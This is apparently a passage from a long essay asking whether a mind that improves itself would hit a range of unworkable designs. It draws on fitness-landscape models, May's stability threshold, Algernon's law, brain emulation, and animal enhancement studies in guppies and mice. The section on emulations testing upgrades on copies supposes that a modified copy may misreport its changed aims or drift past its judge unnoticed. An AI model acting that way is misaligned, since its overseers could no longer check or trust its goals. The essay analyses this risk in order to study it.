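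A rough calculation shows how much the width of the valley matters. In a population of a million where each of two mutations occurs once in 100,000 births, ten individuals per generation acquire the first mutation. If it reduces their offspring by 10%, each founds a line that averages ten members before it dies out. That makes 100 carriers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the second mutation, so the combination appears about once in 1,000 generations. If one in ten of these double mutants goes on to spread, the population crosses the valley about once in 10,000 generations. Adding one more equally harmful step makes a crossing 10,000 times rarer, or about once in 100 million generations.

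Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a little recombination, the mixing of genes between individuals, can cut the time to cross a valley by several orders of magnitude. But frequent recombination can make crossing practically impossible for a large population if each mutation is harmful enough on its own. A mind that copies itself can cross valleys as a population does. Some AI agents that rewrite their own programs work similarly, keeping inferior earlier versions to build on.

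A search can fail to reach a landscape's peak even when there are no valleys to cross. According to *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019), biologists had long assumed that a population on an unchanging landscape soon reaches a local peak. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev challenged this assumption by constructing biologically reasonable landscapes on which the time needed to find a local peak grows faster than any power of the number of genes.

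An older construction by the mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty shows how a simple landscape can have such a long climb. With one part, the climb takes one step. When a part is added, the search climbs as before and then switches the new part on. This reverses which changes to the other parts are improvements, so the search has to go back through all its earlier steps. The climb therefore takes 3 steps with two parts, 7 with three, and 2ᴺ − 1 with N. With 100 parts, a search that made a billion improvements a second would need about 40 trillion years, but one that switched the last part first would reach the peak in a single step. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) notes that many later constructions follow Klee and Minty's model.

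That search takes unlucky steps, but sensible rules can also be slow. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes landscapes with a single peak where always choosing the best available step can take exponentially long, while choosing any upward step at random reaches the peak quickly.

These results count against the idea that removing the valleys would make the best designs reachable. They support a barrier less strongly, because a search on a long climb can always find another improvement. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) presents the difficulty of reaching a peak as allowing evolution to continue without end. A mind on such a climb would keep improving, though perhaps by very little at a time.

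### How a growing system becomes unstable

The NK model assumes that every design works to some degree, while May's model is about whether a system keeps working at all. In 1970, Gardner and Ashby ran computer trials of random systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables, and their results suggested that stability collapses suddenly once enough of the variables interact. Two years later, May derived the threshold for large systems.

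His system has S parts, which in ecology are species. Each part would return to its resting level by itself after a disturbance, at a rate set to 1. Any part affects any other with probability C. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

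The square root appears because each part is pushed by about SC others. The pushes have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their total is typically about σ√(SC). The system is stable if the parts' tendency to return to rest is stronger than this total. Jacquet and colleagues (2016) use a variable for the strength of that tendency in place of the 1, so a larger system can be stable if its parts regulate themselves more strongly.

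Suppose C is 0.1 and σ is 0.3. With 100 parts, σ√(SC) is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and the system is stable. With 120 parts, it is 0.3 × √12, or about 1.04, and small disturbances grow. The limit for stability is about 111 parts. None of the added parts is faulty, and a builder who had safely enlarged the system from 50 parts to 100 would have had little warning of the instability.

The calculation holds C fixed, so each part gains connections as the system grows. If each part instead keeps about ten connections, σ√(SC) stays at 0.95 whether the system has 100 parts or a million. This matches the NK result, where larger designs stayed easy to improve if each part depended on only a few others. It also matches Sandberg's fictional account of minds that go mad because they expand without reorganising.

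Dividing a system into blocks can also help. May used Gardner and Ashby's trials to compare two systems of 12 species. When 15% of the possible connections were spread over the whole system, it was almost never stable, but when the connections were confined to three separate blocks of four species, it was stable 35% of the time. This means each block was stable about 70% of the time, so a designer could test the blocks one by one and replace the unstable ones. But blocks with no connections between them would hardly form a single mind, and connecting them brings back some of the risk of instability.

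Stability also depends on how the species interact. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* shows that a network of predators and prey can be arbitrarily large and complex and still be stable, provided that each pair is tightly coupled. In each pair, one species' gain is the other's loss, so a rise in either tends to correct itself. Competition and mutual benefit make a system less stable. Arranging the predators and prey in a realistic food web also lowers the chance of stability. The Allesina Lab, a group of theoretical ecologists, points out that May's result is hard to reconcile with the great diversity of real ecosystems. The likely explanation is that real ecosystems are not random in the way his model assumes.

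Even where May's condition applies, it describes a limit on size rather than a gap, because with C and σ fixed, no larger system becomes stable again. A builder can get beyond the limit without passing through unstable designs by reducing σ. In the system of 100 parts, reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.25 lowers σ√(SC) from 0.95 to 0.79. Growing the system to 150 parts then raises σ√(SC) to only 0.97, so every step is stable. Weaker interactions might make a mind less capable, which would restore the gap, but May's model has no measure of capability.

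### What would have to be true of minds

The NK model predicts that a growing mind will get stuck only if a change to one part of the mind alters the value of changes to many other parts, and the number of such dependencies rises as the mind grows. A designer can limit some of these dependencies. Programmers divide software into modules that interact in limited ways, partly so that they can improve one module without spoiling the rest. A mind that arose through evolution or training may not divide so neatly.

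May's condition would apply to a growing mind only if the strength and density of the mind's connections stayed roughly constant and their signs were close to random. It also assumes that the system has a resting state and that leaving it is a failure, but a working mind changes state all the time. An unstable resting state might lead to runaway activity, or the mind might just settle into another pattern that works equally well.

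Both models also leave out understanding. A blind searcher learns only the scores of the designs it tries. In the three-part example, someone who could read the table of contributions would see that 100 is the best design and go straight to it. A mind that understood its own workings this well could cross many gaps that would stop natural selection.

Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez point out, however, that if a conjecture in complexity theory (FP ≠ PLS) holds, no fast method can find a local peak on every landscape, even with a full description of the landscape and the freedom to jump anywhere on it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* applies similar reasoning to minds. It considers three theories on which evolution has equipped minds with ways of thinking that need little computation. For all three, no algorithm using a reasonable amount of resources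 can reliably find a well-adapted mind, so the difficulty of choosing how to act has only moved from the mind to the process that designs it.

These results apply to methods that must succeed in every case. A self-improving mind only has to find a better design often enough to keep going, not the best design or even a local peak, and a problem that is intractable in general can have many easy instances. To establish a barrier from these results, someone would have to show that finding a design slightly better than a particular mind's current one is among the hard instances.

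## Upgrading a human brain, in the body or as an emulation

Slightly better designs are easier to find for some minds than for others. There is more evidence about the human brain than about any other mind near its level, because billions of people already have slightly different versions of it.

### Algernon's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, gave an early argument that the brain would be hard to improve. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which brain surgery greatly raises the intelligence of a mouse, Algernon, and then of a man, but only for a time. The law is that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". Simple mutations have had many chances to occur, so one that greatly raised intelligence without drawbacks should already have spread through the population. Any simple change that gives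 such a boost therefore probably has side effects that outweigh it.

However, Algernon's law is about reproduction, so it doesn't by itself imply a barrier to greater intelligence. Suppose a mutation adds ten IQ points but halves the number of children its carriers have. Natural selection will remove it, even though nothing is wrong with the minds it produces. The brain could therefore be at a local optimum for leaving descendants while many small changes would still make it more intelligent. To argue from Algernon's law to a gap, someone would have to show that greater intelligence makes a mind work worse.

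Yudkowsky suggests that if constant stimulation made one mental ability take over neurons from others, the person would gain a talent and lose something else. The brain may be tuned to the existing division of neurons, in which case the person would lose more than they gained. He still thinks the exchange could be worthwhile for humanity, since someone with an unprecedented talent might solve problems that nobody else can.

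He also thinks people can get around the law through deliberate planning. They can design a package of changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another. Evolution would need eons to assemble such a package.

*Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, an early mailing-list post about drugs meant to improve thinking, argues from the law that anyone who wants a large improvement must add resources, such as extra or faster neurons, and explain why evolution has not already added them.

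The pseudonymous essayist gwern (2013), in *Algernon's Law*, which borrows Yudkowsky's title, is pessimistic about the methods available now. gwern says that a healthy young person with an IQ in the 130s can do nothing to raise their underlying intelligence by 20 points. People can raise their scores by practising the kinds of question in the test, but gwern compares this to putting a thermometer in hot water to fake a fever. One popular memory exercise, in which people keep track of squares moving on a grid, may mainly make them better at test puzzles that use grids.

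The forum post *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement* calls such pessimism fairly weak and points to the success of iodine supplements and coffee. Iodine is a poor counterexample because it mainly helps people who lack it. Coffee helps healthy people stay alert, but the gain is modest and temporary, and the law is about major enhancements.

### Why later changes might be more dangerous

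In 2009, Yudkowsky made a different argument that comes much closer to a barrier:

1. Natural selection tested each part of the brain alongside the other parts as they were.
2. Such testing makes a system robust only under the conditions in which the tests took place.
3. Changing one part puts the parts around it in conditions that nothing has tested.
4. Each change that the brain survives uses up some of its tolerance, so the next change is more likely to break something.

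In 1996 he had expected few of the brain's mechanisms to depend heavily on one another, because many of them evolved recently. By 2009 he thought that every part relied on its neighbours working in a certain way. The shift matters because a search in the NK model gets stuck only when parts depend on one another.

As evidence that the brain is fragile, he argues that psychosis can result from a neurotransmitter imbalance so subtle that researchers struggle to locate it. But surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. A brain can apparently tolerate a large disturbance of one kind but not a small one of another, so it is misleading to treat its tolerance as a single stock that every change draws on.

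Where there is such a stock, it runs out faster if the changes push in the same direction. Suppose a brain works only while some balance, such as the one between signals that excite neurons and signals that quiet them, stays within ten units of normal. If every upgrade raises the balance by one unit, the eleventh takes the brain out of range. If each upgrade is equally likely to raise or lower it by one unit, the typical distance from normal after n upgrades is √n, so it takes about 100 upgrades to get ten units away. If someone monitored the balance and corrected it after each upgrade, the tolerance might never run out.

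Yudkowsky accepts that such corrections are possible. He imagines an advanced AI that upgrades one part of a brain while adjusting the five parts that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those, for 26 changes in all. If the AI gets each change right 95% of the time, all 26 work only about a quarter of the time, but at 99.9% they all work 97% of the time. On this account, the better the AI understands the brain, the larger the gap it can cross.

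People who upgraded themselves without such help would be in a race. They would have to become intelligent enough to modify themselves skilfully before their brains had taken as many changes as they could bear. Yudkowsky thinks they might succeed, but he regards death as far from the worst risk. Some kinds of madness might take time to appear, and a person might not notice their goals shifting a little with each change to their emotional balance. (He contrasts all this with a cleanly designed AI, which he thought could make a billion verified upgrades in a row.)

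### Williams syndrome as an example

Yudkowsky's main example is the genetic condition Williams syndrome, which he interprets following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. They struggle with arithmetic and with problems about shapes, but Yudkowsky says they often speak early, with complex sentences and a large vocabulary.

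Deacon's explanation is that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are spared. On his account, the frontal lobes then have too much influence relative to the rest of the brain and direct attention towards people and speech. Yudkowsky infers that enlarging the frontal cortex further, as the path from ape to human might suggest, may unbalance the mind if that region becomes too large for the rest of the brain.

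Later research has weakened this interpretation. Most children with the syndrome start speaking late. Their vocabulary is good compared with their spatial skills but usually no better than that of other children their age, and they make grammatical errors. Their sociability is real, but it has another plausible explanation. People with the syndrome lack one copy of a stretch of chromosome 7 that contains more than two dozen genes. People with an extra copy of it often have delayed speech and severe anxiety about separation or social situations. This near-reversal suggests that the number of copies of particular genes affects sociability, whatever the relative sizes of the brain's regions.

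The deletion also affects the heart, blood vessels and many other parts of the body, so the syndrome is a poor test of what happens when one brain region outgrows the others. It is better evidence that a small genetic change can alter several abilities at once, which is the kind of interdependence Yudkowsky's argument requires. We can't infer from it how common harmless changes are.

### Why evolution has not done it already

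In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the evolutionary argument into a method for judging proposed enhancements. Sandberg also wrote the Orion's Arm entry about minds that go mad from expanding. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe updated the method in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). They treat evolution as a very great engineer and ask why, if a change would be beneficial, we have not already evolved it. They find three kinds of good answer.

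First, the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. A larger brain could therefore have starved our ancestors or killed their mothers in childbirth. Food is now plentiful in much of the world, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so Bostrom and colleagues consider it plausible that slightly longer brain growth would have been harmful then but beneficial now. An adult would need little extra food. If the brain uses 400 of the 2,000 calories someone eats in a day, a brain that used 50% more would need another 200, or about two bananas.

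Another possibility is that we value something that evolution did not select for. Contraception is the clearest example. It is obvious why humans did not evolve the ability to turn off their fertility at will, so the lack of that ability doesn't suggest that contraception has a hidden flaw.

Evolution may also have been unable to reach the better design. The human appendix is easily infected, and before modern surgery the infection was often fatal. Smaller appendices are more prone to infection, which may have kept natural selection from shrinking the appendix away. If so, the appendix is at a local optimum, where having none would be better but shrinking it gradually would first make things worse. A surgeon avoids the intermediate stages by removing it in a single operation. Bostrom and colleagues add that a genetic engineer could start from a goal, work out all the changes needed to reach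 it and make them together.

A useful mutation may be rare only because evolution has not had time to spread it. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, not much less than the age of our species.

If none of these answers fits a proposed enhancement, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution, because the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed. For example, they are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and its other functions are poorly understood.

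Most of these answers do not involve a gap between designs. When trade-offs or values have changed, the better design may differ only slightly from the current one. The appendix does involve a gap, but only natural selection is unable to cross it. The challenge is a sensible reason to distrust easy improvements, but not to think that a competent engineer would get stuck.

### Evidence from large brains and high test scores

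If the human brain were already at the edge of a gap, we might expect to see trouble among people with unusually large brains or unusually high intelligence. Neither group shows much sign of it.

People with larger brains do slightly better on cognitive tests. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4, based on papers from 2005 and 2009. In newer samples of more than ten thousand people from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, the correlation is about 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.25, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average would be expected to score only about four IQ points higher. These results suggest that size alone adds little to ability, but they show no sign that ability declines at the top of the normal range of brain size.

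Genetic studies can test the link between intelligence and madness more directly. A genetic correlation measures how far the same gene variants influence two traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. In an analysis of about 270,000 people, the genetic correlation between intelligence and schizophrenia was about −0.2, so the variants that go with higher intelligence scores tend to go with a slightly lower risk of schizophrenia. We would expect the opposite if natural selection had raised intelligence to the point where any further increase risked psychosis. The correlation with autism was about +0.25, which fits a trade-off somewhat better, but it is weak, and many autistic people would not describe autism as a mind breaking down.

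Very high scorers do not seem to have more mental illness either. Researchers compared about 16,000 high scorers in UK Biobank with a much larger group of average scorers. The high scorers had about 30% lower odds of general anxiety and of post-traumatic stress disorder, and the researchers found no mental disorder that was more common among them. Surveys of high-IQ societies have sometimes found more mental illness among members, but unhappy people may have more reason to join. UK Biobank volunteers also tend to be healthier than average, so the study could miss some serious illness at every level of intelligence.

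All this evidence comes from within the range of existing people. Some advocates of genetic enhancement want to go well outside it, to an IQ of 205, which is seven standard deviations above the average. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about one person in 800 billion would score that high, and far fewer than 800 billion people have ever lived.

By 2024, genetic scores could explain about 12% of the variation in IQ. Advocates calculate that someone whose genetic score was ten standard deviations above average should therefore be 10 × √0.12, or about 3.5, standard deviations above average in IQ, a gain of 52 points. Genetic scores that explained more of the variation would yield a larger gain.

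The calculation assumes that the effects of thousands of gene variants keep adding up far beyond the measured range, which someone who believes in a nearby barrier would deny. At least some advocates expect seven standard deviations to be fairly safe, because a few people have probably been born near six. They would not go to fifteen, where a brain might run short of blood supply, room for waste removal, or connections between its two halves.

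### Speeding up or enlarging every part

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that changing every part of the brain in the same proportion is an obvious way to avoid unbalancing it. A designer could speed up all the parts equally, or add neurons everywhere in proportion and then search for better relative sizes. Evolution faced limits on the speed and number of neurons, so Hanson saw no evolutionary reason to expect either change to fail.

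He is right about speed if the brain is a program. A program that runs twice as fast goes through the same steps in the same order, so its parts can't fall out of balance. Its timing may no longer match the world's, which matters because the brain learns partly from the time between events, but a simulated world could run faster too. Speeding up everything in a living brain would be very difficult, since neurons, blood flow and chemical reactions all have their own limits. Either way, speed leaves the design unchanged, so it does not help a mind cross a gap.

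Enlarging a brain proportionally is less straightforward. If the number of neurons doubles and each keeps the same number of connections, each neuron connects to only half as large a share of the others. Keeping that share constant would quadruple the total number of connections. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but about half of a human's, so evolution did not keep the proportion of wiring constant as brains grew. May's stability condition suggests that a growing system may eventually become unstable if each part keeps connecting to the same share of the others.

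The second half of Hanson's proposal partly answers this difficulty. If a designer divides the brain into ten regions and tries three sizes for each, there are 59,049 combinations, which is far too many to test on people but not too many to test in software. Searching these combinations is also much easier than searching every possible wiring of the brain, provided that one of the combinations works.

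Implants could also get around the limits of the skull by adding fast connections between distant parts of a brain, or between two brains, without moving the neurons. Advocates guess that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections. Implants in 2024 offered fewer than 10,000, and electrodes tend to kill nearby neurons. These are hard engineering problems, but nothing about them suggests that minds between the two levels would fail to work.

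### How close brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think as that brain does. Chalmers considers it one route past human-level intelligence, because people might be able to copy a brain without understanding it.

Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A fairly simple simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons take part in some feeding and grooming behaviour. In 2025, another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

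A wiring map is also only part of what an emulation needs. It shows which neurons connect but does not directly show how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change. Neuroscientists understand reasonably well what happens in a neuron within a second, but they know much less about the slower processes, which are essential for learning and for any long train of thought. Programmers would have to fill in the missing details by trial and error until the emulation seemed to work.

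The first emulations might therefore be faulty before anyone tried to improve them. Errors in the deeper parts of the brain could be especially hard to notice. Those parts contain many kinds of cells and are heavily involved in emotions and drives, so an emulation could do well on intelligence tests and still want different things from the person it was copied from.

### Testing upgrades on copies

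Unlike Golem, an emulation could try each upgrade on a copy of itself. Yudkowsky imagined that people who enhanced themselves would do this, though he thought deleting a failed copy might be murder. Others would regard restoring a backup from the day before as only the loss of a day's memories. An emulation that shared Yudkowsky's view might refuse to run many such tests.

Suppose 10% of possible upgrades are good. An emulation that tries one at random will probably harm itself. If it tries a different upgrade on each of 20 copies of itself, the chance that at least one upgrade is good is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, so finding a good upgrade soon stops being the main problem.

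The emulation must still tell which copies have improved. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 upgrades are good, and that its test passes all of them but also passes 5% of the 900 bad ones, or 45. Then only 100 of the 145 accepted upgrades, or 69%, are good. If the emulation adopts one accepted upgrade in each of five such rounds, the chance that all five are good is 0.69⁵, or about 0.16.

Making more copies does not help with this, because it increases the good and bad upgrades that pass in the same proportion. Things get much worse if good upgrades become rarer:

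| Share of upgrades that are good | Copies needed for an 88% chance of a good one | Share of accepted upgrades that are good | Chance that five rounds all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 90% | 58% |
| 10% | 20 | 69% | 16% |
| 1% | 210 | 17% | about 1 in 7,500 |

When good upgrades become ten times rarer, the emulation needs about ten times as many copies, which may be easy to make. But for 69% of the upgrades it accepts to still be good, it also needs a test that passes about a tenth as many bad ones. If each upgrade makes the next good one harder to find, as in Kauffman and Levin's blind jumps, the emulation's tests have to improve at the same pace.

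A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If it also passes 5% of bad upgrades, independently of the first, then 98% of the upgrades that pass both are good, and the chance that five rounds all succeed is 0.89. But every available test may miss some kinds of harm. If 1% of bad upgrades cause such undetectable harm, at most 92% of accepted upgrades are good, however many tests the emulation uses, and the chance of five successful rounds is at most 0.65.

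Restoring an earlier copy can undo harm that shows up later. If every bad upgrade were detected before the next round, the emulation could undo it and try again. With 69% of accepted upgrades good, five successful upgrades would take about seven rounds on average. A copy that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain lives through a year in under nine hours, so slow-developing madness would have time to appear before anyone adopted the upgrade.

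The original may be able to judge the ability of a copy that is cleverer than itself. Checking a proof or a working machine is often easier than inventing one, so the original can set problems it cannot solve but whose answers it can check. These problems would have to be varied and new. Otherwise a copy could pass by getting better at the test without becoming cleverer, as gwern suspects happens with much brain training.

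Aims are harder to check. A copy that says its aims are unchanged may be mistaken, or its new aims may give it a reason to lie. Small shifts can also add up if each version judges only the next one. Suppose a judge overlooks any change in aims smaller than 2%. After 50 changes just below that size, all in the same direction, almost nothing of the original aims may be left. The emulation could prevent this by keeping the first version and having it judge every successor, so that the total change stays below 2%. But the first version is also the least intelligent, and as its successors become more intelligent, it may no longer understand their aims well enough to compare them with its own.

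## Animals bred or engineered for larger or better-learning brains

Biologists have bred fish for larger brains and engineered mice to learn faster. Because nobody can yet test an upgrade on a copy of a human brain, these experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a brain stops working when someone changes it beyond its usual design.

To make sense of the results, we have to separate side effects from breakdowns. An altered animal suffers side effects if it learns better but breeds more slowly, dies younger or feels more pain. Its mind breaks down if it learns, perceives or acts worse than an unaltered animal. Algernon's law covers both, but only a breakdown could mark the start of a range of unworkable designs between existing minds and more intelligent ones.

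### Guppies bred for larger brains

*Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* describes how Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred Trinidadian guppies for larger or smaller brains, starting with three stocks of 75 pairs. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first. They then raised the offspring of the pairs whose brains were largest or smallest for their body size, and repeated this every generation.

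*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations, females from the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger for their body size than females from the small-brained lines. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) examined 53 females from the fifth generation, when the difference had grown to 15%. The larger brains had 12% more neurons, at about the same density. The main brain regions had kept their proportions, so breeding had enlarged the whole brain, much as Hanson suggested doing to a human brain.

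The larger brains seem to help with learning. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013), females found food beside a card with either two or four symbols. The researchers later put up the cards without food and noted which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the small-brained fish might not have fed during training and so might have had no chance to learn. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no other food and that all of them ate every day. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), the reward was access to a female instead of food, and large-brained males learned their way through a maze faster. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, brain size did not predict how 96 females went about learning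 a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching.

The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, fewer offspring and a weaker innate immune response, the body's first line of defence. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019, *Large brains, short life*) kept 60 guppies in separate tanks with plenty of food and no predators. The large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, 18% less than the 1,274 days for the small-brained fish. These drawbacks are serious, but none of them looks like a breakdown of the fish's minds.

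However, selection didn't enlarge the brains much. The 15% is the difference between lines bred for larger and smaller brains. If both lines changed equally, the large-brained fish had brains only about 7% larger than those of the original stock. Individual brains in the neuron-counting study ranged from 3.8 to 6.4 milligrams, so an average large-brained guppy would probably not have stood out among its ancestors. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* notes that such a quick response in every stock suggests that functioning guppies already carried the necessary gene variants, which selection then brought together.

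Enlarging a single region tests more directly Yudkowsky's worry that a brain becomes unbalanced when one part outgrows the rest. A separate set of guppy lines differs by about 10% in the size of the telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain that is important for learning and decisions. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* reports that males with a larger telencephalon showed more self-control. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that shoals of fish with a larger telencephalon decided faster when a predator threatened them, while *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports no change in how shoals moved together. The proportions of brain regions also differ among wild guppies, according to *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across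 wild guppy populations* (Reyes, Bittar and colleagues, 2022), which studied 18 populations in Colombia. Guppy brains evidently tolerate some variation in the balance between regions, though a 10% difference is only a mild test.

In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the guppy results to other species and said she would like to see similar research on mammals such as mice. Most of the work on mice has instead altered one gene at a time.

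### Mice with better memories

In 1999, the neurobiologist Joe Tsien and his colleagues reported making mice whose forebrains produce extra NR2B. This protein forms part of a receptor that helps the brain link events. The receptor opens only if a neuron receives a chemical signal from another neuron while it is already active. It then lets in calcium, which starts a process that strengthens the connection between the two. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer. Young animals have more NR2B than adults, so the extra protein made the adult mice's receptors more like those of young mice.

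Lee's 2014 review, *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, reports that these mice were better than their ordinary littermates at finding a platform hidden under water and at remembering where they had received a shock. They also lost the fear faster once the shocks stopped, and they kept their advantage into old age. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, made the same change in rats, whose memory also improved.

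Two years after the first report, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to inflamed tissue. The extra NR2B was also active in two forebrain regions that process pain. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports that animals without the added gene also produced more NR2B in one of these regions during lasting inflammation. If a brain strengthens its connections more readily, both pain and memories may therefore last longer. An engineer might avoid much of the added pain by confining the extra NR2B to regions that store memories.

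Many other changes improve memory. Lee lists 47 kinds of altered mice with better memory, though most changes to genes active in the brain make it worse. We can't tell from a list of successes how common they are, but the list shows that an ordinary laboratory mouse is not at a local optimum for these tests. Two of the 47 kinds were better than normal mice in the water maze but worse at remembering where they had received a shock, so the drawbacks of such changes can be mental as well as physical.

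The protein p25 activates an enzyme that neurons use for signalling. When researchers switched p25 on briefly in the forebrains of mice, the neurons formed more connections and the mice learned better, but chronic activation made learning worse. This shows a limit to one kind of change, but it is not yet evidence of a gap between workable designs, because nobody has found a better design beyond that limit.

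### Human cells and genes in other animals

The groups of Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, which support neurons and influence the connections between them. *Human astrocytes* explains that the mice had weakened immune systems and that the cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus. Many became astrocytes, a star-shaped type of glia, and kept the large size and fast signals of human astrocytes. They also connected to the mouse astrocytes and touched more synapses than mouse astrocytes do. According to *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*, the mice had stronger signals between neurons and learned better.

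The last common ancestor of mice and humans lived more than 70 million years ago, so natural selection had never tested mouse neurons alongside such cells. The mice still learned better, which counts against Yudkowsky's argument that untested conditions are likely to break a brain. But such experiments are hard to interpret. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* reports that human glia survived in mice for at least 18 months, most of a mouse's life, and that the mice did better at spatial learning if the glia carried a mutation linked to inherited Alzheimer's disease. The researchers urge caution about the whole method.

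Others have added human genes that enlarge the cortex. ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans, increases the number of basal progenitors, cells in the developing brain that divide to produce neurons. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, tested it in ferrets. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* and *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* summarise that experiment and several others:

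| Animal | How researchers added the gene | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse embryos | Temporarily | More progenitors, and in half of the cases folds in a normally smooth cortex |
| Ferrets | Temporarily, before birth | A longer period of neuron production and more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex |
| Marmoset fetuses | Permanently, at a natural level of activity | A larger, folded cortex with more upper-layer neurons |
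| Mice raised to adulthood | Permanently, at a natural level of activity | A larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons, and better cognitive abilities |

The marmosets, which are monkeys, are humans' closest relatives among these animals. But the researchers studied them only as fetuses, so nobody knows how well their enlarged brains would have worked.

Two other human sequences had similar effects in mice. The human gene SERPINA3 gave adult mice a thicker, folded cortex and improved their cognition, according to *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice*. HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a gene is. Mice with the human version grew a larger cortex than mice with the chimpanzee version. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* cautions that the experiment did not control for where in the genome each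 version was inserted, which can affect the result.

A folded cortex is well outside the normal range for a mouse. Yet the adult mice with ARHGAP11B or SERPINA3 had more neurons and better cognition without anyone redesigning the rest of the brain. A growing brain partly organises itself, which helps it adapt to changes made before birth. This would probably help less with changes made to an adult brain.

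### Why one success says little about the fifth

None of these engineering experiments gave the same animal several separate enhancements. Lee describes the nearest case, in which researchers combined two genetic changes in mice. Mice with an overactive form of the H-ras gene learned better than usual. A mutation affecting the protein synapsin had no measurable effect on learning by itself, but it cancelled the improvement in mice that had both changes.

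Testing one change at a time cannot reveal a clash like this, however likely clashes are. Suppose every enhancement is safe alone, but any two have an independent 10% chance of clashing. Five enhancements form ten pairs, so the chance that all five are compatible is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With ten enhancements, there are 45 pairs and the chance falls below 1%.

Some clashes between changes are easy to foresee. Several changes on Lee's list weaken the signals that quiet neurons, or make neurons more excitable, and Lee expects this to help only within an appropriate range. Combining them would increase excitation further, and too much excitation can cause seizures. Someone who understood the mechanisms could instead combine changes that act on different processes. The 47 changes allow about 1.5 million sets of five, which is plenty to choose from but far too many to test one by one.

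The guppies are a partial exception, because five generations of selection probably combined many small genetic changes in the same fish. The difference between the lines kept growing, and the fish remained viable. But breeding weeds out bad combinations, since a fish that cannot feed or mate leaves no offspring. An engineer who made as many changes at once would not have that protection.

### From ape to human

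Human evolution combined far more changes than any laboratory has. One measure of the result is neuron count. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and gorillas about 30 billion, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a way to count neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei. They count the nuclei in small samples, then use a stain that marks neurons to work out how many the whole brain contained.

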